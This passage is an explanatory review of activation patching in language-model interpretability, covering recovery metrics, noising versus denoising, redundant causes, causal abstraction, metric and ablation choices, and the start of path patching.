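# Activation Patching and the Explanation of Lost Abilities in Language Models

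## What activation patching is and what it is asked to explain

Activation patching is a technique for studying how a neural network works internally. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of the intermediate numbers it computes. The researcher then runs the network again under different conditions, replacing the matching numbers with the saved ones. If the output changes, the replaced numbers matter to that output. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out in detail how trained networks compute their outputs. Since about 2020, researchers have applied it mostly to language models.

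Most early studies used activation patching to find the parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour, such as recalling a fact or picking the right name to end a sentence. Researchers now also use it to diagnose why a model has stopped answering correctly after someone rewords the prompt, compresses the model, trains it on something new, or tries to make it forget something. They copy an activation from a working run into a failing one, and if the correct answer returns, this looks like a way to find out what broke.

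### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling them to sum to one. The probabilities therefore depend only on differences between logits. A token whose logit is 4 higher than another's is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable.

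Between the tokens and the logits there is a running sum. The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, several hundred long in a small model), and every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own but through which all the layers pass their results. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the sum for token position *i* and layer *l* as

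$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *h* is the residual stream, *a* the contribution of the layer's attention heads and *m* that of its MLP layer. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of what it finds there, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. After the last layer the model computes the logits for the next token from the vector at the final position, so anything an earlier word contributes to the answer has to travel there through attention heads.

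The weights of a model are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are what the weights compute from a particular input. Patching changes activations and leaves weights alone.

Researchers usually call the components behind a behaviour a circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat the whole model as a graph, with components such as attention heads as nodes and the interactions between them as edges, and define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. To test a circuit by itself, they replace every node outside it with that node's average activation. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the resulting output matches the whole model's. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically do not claim to have found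 the smallest set of components that can produce the behaviour, and that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompt that produced it.

### One experiment, step by step

Wang and colleagues studied a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The rule is to choose the name that is not the subject of the last clause. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects and gave them to GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 examples, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

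The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because GPT-2 small gets some of the prompts wrong, and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. (The 99.3% compares only the two names. A stricter test, in which the right name has to beat every other token as well, would probably account for much of the gap.)

A patching experiment on the Mary and John prompt needs three runs. The figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

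In the intact run, the researcher gives the model the unchanged prompt and saves the model's activations. The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 4.

For the damaged run, the researcher changes the second "John" to "Alice", so the prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". Neither Mary nor John is now the giver, so nothing in the sentence favours one over the other, and the logit difference is 0. Both prompts are fourteen tokens long, counting the comma, so every position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

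In the patched run, the model processes the Alice prompt again, but the researcher overwrites its activation at one place with the saved one. Suppose this place is the residual stream at the tenth token, where the two prompts differ, just after the sixth layer. From there on the model computes as usual. Heads in the later layers can now read from the tenth position whatever the intact run had computed about John by that point, including that the name is a repeat. But heads in the first six layers have already carried some information about Alice to the last four positions, and the patch does not remove it. The patch raises the logit difference to 3.

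The intact run here is the donor and the damaged run the recipient. Recovery is the share of the gap between them that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{damaged}}{\text{intact} - \text{damaged}} = \frac{3 - 0}{4 - 0} = 0.75$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the intact result. The value falls below 0 if the patch pushes the model further from the right answer, and exceeds 1 if the patch overshoots the intact result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise logit differences this way. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in masked tokens, applies the same formula to the probability of the right answer and reports the result as a percentage. The choice of measure can change which components look important.

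The recovery figure also depends on the choice of damage, so it means little unless the reader knows what the damaged run was. If the researcher had changed the second "John" to "Mary", the right answer would have become "John", and the damaged logit difference would have been near −4. A patched value of 3 would then have meant a recovery of 7/8, or 0.875.

Each patch tests one place, so researchers repeat the third run across the model and average the results over many prompts. With 12 layers and 14 positions, there are 168 places to patch the residual stream. In this example, 108 of them cannot show any effect, because the first nine tokens are the same in both prompts and information moves only forward through the text. A patch at the final position after the last layer must give a recovery of 1, because the model computes its logits from that vector alone. Only the other places can give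 informative results. Researchers can also copy from the damaged run into the intact one to see whether the answer disappears. They call this noising and the original direction denoising, and the two support different conclusions.

### Origins and names

The logic of activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, discusses a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that runs through the aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug while giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. This is rarely possible with patients, because it requires knowing how the same person would behave both treated and untreated, but with a neural network it only takes two runs. Vig, Gehrmann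 and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators instead of aspirin. For example, they gave a model the prompt "The nurse said that", set a neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man" instead of "nurse", and measured how much the odds of "he" against "she" changed.

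In the same year, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. It is the same operation, used to test a more specific prediction. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. If some location in the network holds the sum of the first two, then copying that location's activation from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should make the output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Predicting a particular new answer is a harder test than predicting the return of an old one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later built a general theory around such interventions.

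Meng and colleagues call their version "causal tracing". They damage a run by adding random noise to the vectors of the tokens that name the subject. Zhang and Nanda treat activation patching, causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis as one technique, and Heimersheim and Nanda add "resample ablation" to the list. Heimersheim and Nanda also advise against the term "causal tracing", because some papers use it only for the version with noise and others use it for any copying from an intact run into a damaged one. The usual terms in the literature are "clean" for the intact run and "corrupted" for the damaged one.

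### Four ways to lose an answer

In the Alice example, the model worked normally, but the researcher changed the question so that "Mary" was no longer the answer. Changing the question works for finding components, but a capability loss is a drop in performance on a task the model could do before. At least four kinds of change can cause such a loss.

Changing a prompt does not change the model's weights. If a model answers a prompt correctly but fails when the prompt is reworded in a way that keeps the same right answer, it still has the ability, and returning to the old wording will show this. Something in the new prompt keeps the model from using that ability.

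Compression changes a model's weights to make it smaller or faster. Quantisation rounds each weight so that it can be stored with fewer bits, and pruning sets some weights to zero. The prompt stays the same, but the network differs slightly almost everywhere.

Further training also changes the weights, this time for a new objective, and can weaken older abilities as a side effect. In 2020 experiments, Geiger and colleagues taught several networks to handle negation by giving them extra training on sentences that contained it. In the process, one of them, a recurrent network of a kind that predates the transformer, fell from 87.9% to 56.9% on the general inference test it had originally been trained for. A transformer given similar extra training fell only from 90.8% to 90.5%. In unlearning, developers train a model to forget something, so the loss is intended.

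The last kind changes activations directly and leaves the prompt and weights unchanged. One form is the noise used by Meng and colleagues. Another is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on the indirect object task when they knocked out any single MLP layer other than the first, but could not do it at all when they knocked out every MLP layer after the first. Testing one component at a time would have missed that dependence. This is a small example of distributed computation, in which a behavior depends on many components and no single one accounts for it.

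When researchers edit a prompt or ablate a component, they know exactly what changed and where. Compression and further training change millions of weights or more at once, so researchers have to find out which of those changes made the model stop giving the right answer.

### Patching between two versions of a model

Cross-model patching adapts the method to models with damaged weights. The original model and the altered copy receive the same prompt, and activations from the original are patched into the copy. The recovery formula stays the same. For example, if the original scores "Mary" 4 above "John", a compressed copy scores it 1 above, and the compressed copy with one patched activation scores it 2.5 above, recovery is (2.5 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.5.

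Patching between two versions of a model works only if an activation means roughly the same thing in both. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjusting every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Two models trained separately could therefore behave alike but represent the same information with different numbers, and a vector copied from one would be meaningless in the other. A compressed or fine-tuned copy starts from the original's weights, so its activations should stay comparable, though this assumption becomes less safe the longer the copy is trained. If pruning has removed an entire head or layer, the pruned model has no matching place to patch.

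A cross-model patch is also less selective than one between prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend pairs of prompts because the researcher can choose what differs. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" picks out the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the first sentence picks out those that deal with the language. A researcher patching between two versions of a model can't make this choice, because the patch undoes everything the weight changes have done to that activation at once.

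Errors also accumulate across layers, so in a compressed copy the residual stream after the sixth layer contains the errors of all six. A patch there removes them together at that position and passes an intact vector to the six later layers, which are still damaged. If recovery is 0.75, the later layers can evidently still do much of their work when they start from a good vector. But that figure could result from one badly rounded layer among the first six or from small errors spread evenly over all of them. Restoring the precision of a single layer would repair the copy in the first case and do little in the second. The copied vector may also already contain "Mary", worked out by the original model, and carry the name past a step that remains broken in the copy. This leaves open what a researcher learns about why an answer was lost when restoring an activation brings it back.

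## What a patch can show in principle

### Total, direct and indirect effects

An experiment on one component has four possible results. The logit difference is $Y(r, c)$ when the model runs under condition $r$ and the component's activation comes from condition $c$. Each condition is either intact (I) or damaged (D), and intact and damaged runs can differ in the prompt or in the weights. The unpatched results are $Y(I,I)$ and $Y(D,D)$. Denoising the component gives $Y(D,I)$, and noising it gives $Y(I,D)$.

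With the damaged run as the baseline, Pearl's definitions become

$$\text{total effect} = Y(I,I) - Y(D,D)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(D,I) - Y(D,D)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(I,D) - Y(D,D)$$

The indirect effect is what passes through the chosen component. The direct effect is what reaches the output by every other route, including routes through several other components. A denoising patch measures the indirect effect, and recovery is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. A noising patch measures the direct effect, because it leaves every route intact except the one through the chosen component. The drop that noising causes, $Y(I,I) - Y(I,D)$, is therefore the total effect minus the direct effect. These values are exact for a single pair of runs, but they become estimates when a researcher averages over a sample of prompts and generalises to others of the same kind.

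In a linear system the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, so the drop from noising equals the gain from denoising. Language models are not linear, and there the two can differ by

$$[Y(I,I) - Y(I,D)] - [Y(D,I) - Y(D,D)]$$

This difference is the interaction between the component and the rest of the run, or how much more the component contributes when everything else is intact than when everything else is damaged. In one version of Pearl's aspirin example, the whole effect comes from the interaction. A patient takes aspirin only while on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The total effect of the drug is a full recovery. If the patient gets the drug but aspirin stays at its usual drug-free level, which is none, nothing happens, so the direct effect is zero. If the patient gets aspirin without the drug, the indirect effect is also zero, assuming aspirin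 alone cures nothing.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, which it is if restoring that activation alone in a damaged run brings the answer back. They describe noising as a test of whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. If the answer disappears when only that activation is damaged in an otherwise intact run, the activation was necessary.

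Both conclusions hold only for the chosen pair of runs. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" does not detect any component that makes the model answer with a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs. So a "sufficient" activation is sufficient only in combination with everything the damaged run still does correctly.

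Suppose the damage affects only two heads, A and B, and reduces the logit difference from 4 to 0. What a patch will show depends on how the heads combine.

If either head is enough, noising A changes nothing, because B still supplies the answer, and denoising either head restores all 4 points. If both heads are necessary, noising A alone destroys the answer, while denoising A alone restores nothing because B is still damaged. If the heads' effects simply add, with each contributing 2 points, noising either head removes 2 points and denoising either restores 2.

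| How A and B combine | Intact | A noised | A denoised | Damaged | Noising drops of A and B, summed | Denoising gains of A and B, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 200% |
| The model needs both | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200% | 0% |
| They add | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Percentages from single patches are therefore shares of the loss only in the additive case. A researcher who only denoises will wrongly conclude that neither head matters when the model needs both, and one who only noises will make the same mistake when either head alone is enough.

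The pattern also depends on which components were damaged. If compression had harmed A but spared B, and the model needs both, denoising A would recover 100% and denoising B would recover nothing. The model relies on B just as heavily, but B does not differ between the two runs.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these arrangements, which they call OR, AND and ADDER gates, in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They searched for circuits of connections between components, once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Removing one AND connection changed them about as much as removing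 two. Removing one OR connection changed them little, and removing two ADDER connections changed them much more than removing one. The OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, as expected of backups, while the AND connections typically came from components with different functions.

The labels depend partly on how many connections each search returns. If the noising search returns many more than the denoising search, some additive connections are mislabelled AND. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the two circuits the same size, a reasonable convention that doesn't guarantee correct labels. The proportions of the three types also varied with the search method. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that all three arrangements occur in a real model, but weak evidence about how common each one is.

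### A loss spread over forty heads

Suppose that compression lowers the right answer's margin over its best competitor from +3 to −1, and that forty heads contribute additively to this 4-point loss, each accounting for 0.1 points.

Restoring one head moves the margin from −1 to −0.9. Recovery is 0.1/4, or 2.5%, and the model still gives the wrong answer. This is true of every one of the forty, so a researcher who measures accuracy will record no recovery for any head and may conclude that heads have nothing to do with the loss. Restoring ten heads produces a tie. Restoring eleven brings the margin to +0.1 and the right answer comes back, although the patches have closed only 27.5% of the gap. (Over many prompts the jump would be less abrupt, because some prompts will happen to have margins just below zero, where a single head can tip the balance.)

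Patching any eleven of the forty heads would bring the answer back, and there are about 2.3 billion ways to choose them. A search that stops as soon as the answer returns will find one of these sets, which might look like a compact circuit. Noising gives a different count. Starting from +3, a researcher has to damage 31 heads before the answer changes.

The logit difference is a better measure than accuracy here because it registers each change of 0.1. But a search that discards components with effects below, say, 5% will discard all forty heads. Restoring heads in groups is more informative. If their contributions add, restoring ten heads recovers 25%, twenty 50% and thirty 75%. If all forty are needed at once, recovery stays at zero until the last head is restored.

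### Where the damage arises, where it shows, and where the ability is

The damage can arise in one part of a model and first show in the output at another, and the model can store the ability in a third. A map of recovery values across the model can seem to identify all three places at once.

A hypothetical compressed model no longer completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the original model, the MLP layer in layer 3 identifies the landmark, the one in layer 5 supplies the city, and a head in layer 9 copies the city to the final position. Compression has damaged only the weights in layer 3. The damage first affects the output at layer 9, when the head writes the wrong city into the vector that determines the next token. Layer 5 still stores the link between the Colosseum and Rome, but it now receives the wrong input.

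Patching any one of three activations from the original model (the output of layer 3, the output of layer 5, or the head in layer 9) gives 100% recovery, so the map doesn't distinguish the broken part from the intact ones. Copying weights between the models instead of activations would single out layer 3, because only its weights differ. To find the stored fact, the researcher needs a different kind of evidence, such as evidence that layer 5 takes in the landmark and outputs the city.

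Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to explain why late patches succeed so easily. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination by raising "Prize". The damaged prompt consists of random words. Denoising the head fails because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron works because its saved activation comes from a run in which both words were present and the head had already copied "Nobel". A patch to a late component therefore includes the results of all the earlier computation that the component depended on.

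The extreme case is patching the whole final residual stream, which alone determines the logits. In Pearl's terms, no path bypasses it, so the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect equals the total effect. Recovery would be 100% whether the damage came from a reworded prompt, one bad head or rounding errors in every layer, so the result doesn't show where the damage occurred. (Between two versions of a model, this assumes that both compute logits from the final vector in the same way.) Between two prompts given to the same model, patching the residual stream at every position after any layer also guarantees full recovery. Full recovery isn't guaranteed when patching from an original model into a compressed copy, because the remaining layers are still the copy's. Any shortfall then measures the harm those layers do.

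Noising has a similar problem, familiar to neuroscientists from lesion studies, in which they infer what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong without it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied this reasoning to a simulation of a processor that engineers understand completely, the 3,510-transistor chip from the Atari games console. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 were necessary for some games but not others, and some of those for only one.

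Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call such a part a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistors implement simple operations such as adding binary digits, and a game fails without one of them because it happens to rely on that operation. The test correctly showed that the parts were necessary but still gave the wrong idea of what they do. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. Activation patching comes closer to this than lesioning does when the two runs differ only in a well-chosen detail of the prompt, but not when one run comes from the original model and the other from a compressed model.

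### Causes that one patch at a time will miss

Patching relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which A causes B if B would not have happened without A. Philosophers have long known of cases where this idea works poorly, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies them to neural networks.

In one of these cases, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle would still break if either one hadn't thrown, so by the counterfactual test neither of them broke it. This is overdetermination, the "either is enough" row of the table above. In a variant, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's gets there. Mueller uses the philosophers' term for this, preemption, and gives as examples the backup heads that take over when a researcher removes the main ones. A researcher can find the main head by noising,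 but can find the backup this way only after removing the main head.

Dependence also does not always pass along a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component in a network can shape an intermediate result without measurably affecting the answer. Mueller looked at a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model, where a feature for "the next item" appeared in layer 3 with nothing leading into it. Mueller then measured effects on that feature instead of on the answer and found its inputs, which were detectors for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

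Testing combinations of components would catch the redundant causes, but there are too many combinations to test. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets. Mueller's more practical advice is to use varied data and patch in both directions.

Mueller objects to accepting a few missed components for the sake of a tractable search, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions are systematic. Mueller largely grants that effects in a network are matters of degree, so that a redundant component usually still makes some measurable difference, and acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, as opposed to preemption. But researchers tend to apply a cut-off to these graded effects, so they can still miss redundant components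 whose effects are small. Chen and colleagues later reported OR connections which show that the redundancy is real, at least in GPT-2 small, though some of these may be backups of the kind Mueller would class as preemption.

### When an algorithm counts as an explanation

Recovery says where an intervention works. To say what the component computes, a researcher needs a hypothesis about the algorithm, and *Causal Abstraction* sets out when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. The researcher first matches each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network. Then every intervention on the algorithm must have the same result as the matching intervention on the network. For interchange interventions, with a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, the condition is

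$$N(b;\ Z \leftarrow Z(s)) = A(b;\ V \leftarrow V(s))$$

where $N$ is the network's output, $A$ the algorithm's output, $V$ a variable in the algorithm and $Z$ the part of the network matched to it. The share of interventions for which the equation holds is the interchange intervention accuracy, so an algorithm can fit partially. In this framework, ordinary mediation analysis corresponds to a very small algorithm, a chain of three variables: input, mediator and output.

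The theory assumes that the researcher already has a candidate algorithm and that its variables occupy separate parts of the network. The second assumption rarely holds for individual neurons, because information tends to be spread over many of them. *Causal Abstraction* extends the theory to variables that share neurons, provided that a change of coordinates separates them. Distributed alignment search is a method for finding such coordinates. According to *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), it rotates the activations from both runs, swaps the part that is supposed to hold the variable, and rotates the result back before the model continues. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that copying individual neurons is the special case without rotation.

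This helps with distributed computation up to a point. In the forty-head example, a researcher could look for a direction in the residual stream where the forty contributions are summed, and reverse the whole loss by patching that one direction. The patch would identify the quantity that went wrong, but not how many heads caused the error.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even an explanation that fits perfectly may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could enumerate its circuits. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, the neurons in one of these circuits could be interpreted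 as logic gates in 536 ways. They also started from the algorithm and looked for it in the network, testing two of the 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement. Both formulas fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 placements.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. A search of only the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, found 3,209 valid circuits.

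These are toy networks with yes-or-no variables, and each circuit had to work in isolation, which is a different test from patching a component in a running model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could shrink in large language models but think someone would have to show why. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit did not resolve it. They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This reply is persuasive if the aim is to recover the answer, since any patch that works will do, but less so if the aim is to explain why the answer was lost. Two explanations can place the same step in different parts of the network, and the damage may have affected only one of those parts.

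### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

The match between algorithm and network can itself be the weak point. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping may be any reversible function at all, practically any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
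- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

In the proof, no layer loses information, so every input produces unique activations. An unrestricted mapping can identify the inputs from these activations, look up what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and supply an activation that produces that answer. The mapping, rather than the model, therefore does the computation. In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues fitted an algorithm for the indirect object task to small Pythia models that cannot do the task, and even to untrained ones.

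The proof guarantees that a mapping exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues describe the mapping as a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. The result doesn't apply to an ordinary patch, which copies activations without a trained mapping. The theorem is relevant to claims about what a patched activation represents, but it doesn't affect the recovery figure.

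An obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the fit of linear mappings followed the model's real performance during training much more closely, though they could not give a formal reason to trust it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model holding a causal variable in non-linear form, although small networks trained for the purpose have done so. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear mappings can also join unrelated features into a pathway that imitates the expected variable. In one of its tasks, such a mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

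*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating explanations like statistical estimates, stating their uncertainty and testing them against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

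## How the design of the experiment changes the result

Anyone who runs a patching experiment has to decide how to damage the run, how to score the output and how much of the model to patch at once. Zhang and Nanda tested how much these decisions matter on tasks that other researchers had already analysed, including factual recall, indirect object identification and arithmetic. They varied the method while keeping the model and the task the same, and in several cases this changed which components appeared important.

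### Noise or another prompt

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the prompt. The first adds random noise, as Meng and colleagues did, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The second replaces the key tokens with similar ones, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in".

The factual recall experiment used 145 pairs of prompts and GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. It patched the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with swapped tokens. Across different numbers of patched layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped tokens. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper result, so noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak.

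On the indirect object task, they damaged the second mention of the repeated name and patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time. They counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the score, noise and swapping each found six of the thirteen heads in the main groups that Wang and colleagues had identified, but the two sets of six shared at most four heads. Noise also made one early head look harmful, although other evidence shows that it helps.

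The likely reason is that noise produces vectors that did not occur in training, so later components behave in ways they would not on real text. Zhang and Nanda looked at the name mover heads, which copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. On intact prompts, an average of 0.58 of these heads' attention went to the right name. After a swap, the pattern was the same with the two names' roles reversed. After noise, the attention was split, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally steer the name movers brought recovery to 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise, presumably because other noisy signals were still reaching the name movers. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but recommend swapping wherever a suitable pair of prompts exists. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still give the right answer with slightly less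 noise than Meng and colleagues used.

An experimenter who swaps tokens must still choose which ones. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they swapped the repeated name, but almost every version of the method found all three when they swapped the first two names. Swapping the repeated name changes which name is the answer but leaves both names in place, so it identifies the heads that determine which name to choose. Swapping the first two changes the names themselves, so it identifies the heads that carry them.

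### Probability or logit difference

A component that lowers the right answer's score is hard to detect by probability. Wang and colleagues had found two such heads in GPT-2 small, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they scored swaps by probability. After the swap, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head had to lower it by at least 0.027 to count as found, and the missed head lowered it by 0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability was only 0.0005 and neither head showed up. Both heads still showed up when measured by logit difference, which has no lower limit.

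The effect of the same contribution on probability also depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability to about 1.5% if it started at 0.2%, but to 88% if it started at 50%. A late component that acts when the answer is already fairly likely therefore looks far more important than an early one that adds just as much to the logit. This can change which parts of a model rank highest. In the factual recall experiment with noise, Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens. The ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the last token had the larger total effect only when measured by probability.

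*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, uses a logit-based score for patching because the probability-based one exaggerates small logit changes once the right answer is already suppressed.

Logit difference can also count damage to the model as recovery. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda gives an example in which the intact run favours "Mary" by 4 and the damaged run favours "John" by 4. A patch that breaks the model and leaves all logits equal gives a difference of 0, which the formula counts as 50% recovery. The usual safeguard is to check whether the right answer's own logit rose. Another option is KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from the intact one, and so penalises any departure, including those unrelated to the task.

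The choice of metric doesn't always matter. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with a score based on an internal vector, on a task about capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B, and found that both identified nearly the same heads and neurons. Checking for such agreement takes little extra computation, since a researcher can compute several scores from the same runs.

### One layer or several

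Meng and colleagues patched several neighbouring MLP layers together because patching a single layer had a small effect. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer separately and adding up the effects. The peak effect of the joint patch was 1.40 times that of the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

Restoring a window of adjacent layers can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The excess is an interaction effect, and it can arise in two ways. If a researcher restores only one layer, the next layer still receives a mostly damaged residual stream and adds a wrong contribution, which a window would overwrite. Or several layers may each supply part of a result that is useless until all the parts are present. In both cases the effect belongs to the whole window, so a plot that assigns it to the middle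 layer is misleading. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

### What to put in place of an ablated component

Ablation needs no second prompt, but something has to replace the component's output. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant background. They instead used the average over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging keeps what the prompts share and removes what varies, so an average over the task's own prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt drawn at random.

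Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that all these methods mix two kinds of harm. They delete information, which is what the researcher wants to measure, but they can also mislead later layers with a value that suggests a different input or contradicts the rest of the run. Li and Janson call this spoofing. Their remedy is to use the constant that does the least damage on average:

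$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M(x; a),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ is the discrepancy between the two. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent.

The methods were tested on attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small in the indirect object task. For the median component, the table compares the damage from the optimal constant with the damage from each method. It also shows how well each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from patching in activations from a sentence with different names.

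| Replacement | Optimal constant's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with patching from another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random other prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

On this reading, almost 90% of the damage from zeroing a typical component is spoofing. The first column alone can't show that the optimal constant is the right choice, because that constant is defined as the one that does the least damage. The second column is better evidence. But the constant can still encode anything the prompts have in common, so a head that does the same essential job on every prompt will look unnecessary.

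The best replacement also depends on the question. If a developer prunes a head by setting its weights to zero, the later layers receive zeros from that head. A researcher who wants to know why the pruned model fails should include the spoofing in the explanation, because it contributes to the failure.

### Patching a path

Patching a component changes everything downstream of it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the change to one route. To measure how a sender head affects the answer through a later receiver head, the researcher takes these steps:

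1. Run the model on the original prompt and on one with different names, and save the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the other prompt and every other head held at its original output. Record the input that the receiver now gets.
3. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and let everything after it compute as usual.

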